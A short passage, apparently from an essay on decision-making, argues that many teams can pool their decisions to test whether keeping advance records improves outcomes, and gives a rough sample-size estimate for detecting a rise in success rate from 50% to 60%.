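A single team is unlikely to prove that it has good strategic judgement, as the sceptics say. But it doesn't need 150 decisions to discover that its training takes three times as long as planned, because an error that large is visible the first time. Many teams can combine their results to test whether advance records improve decisions. If 60 offices each made ten comparable decisions, half with a full record and half without, there would be 300 decisions in each group. That would be about enough to detect a rise in the success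 rate from 50% to 60% if the decisions were independent.
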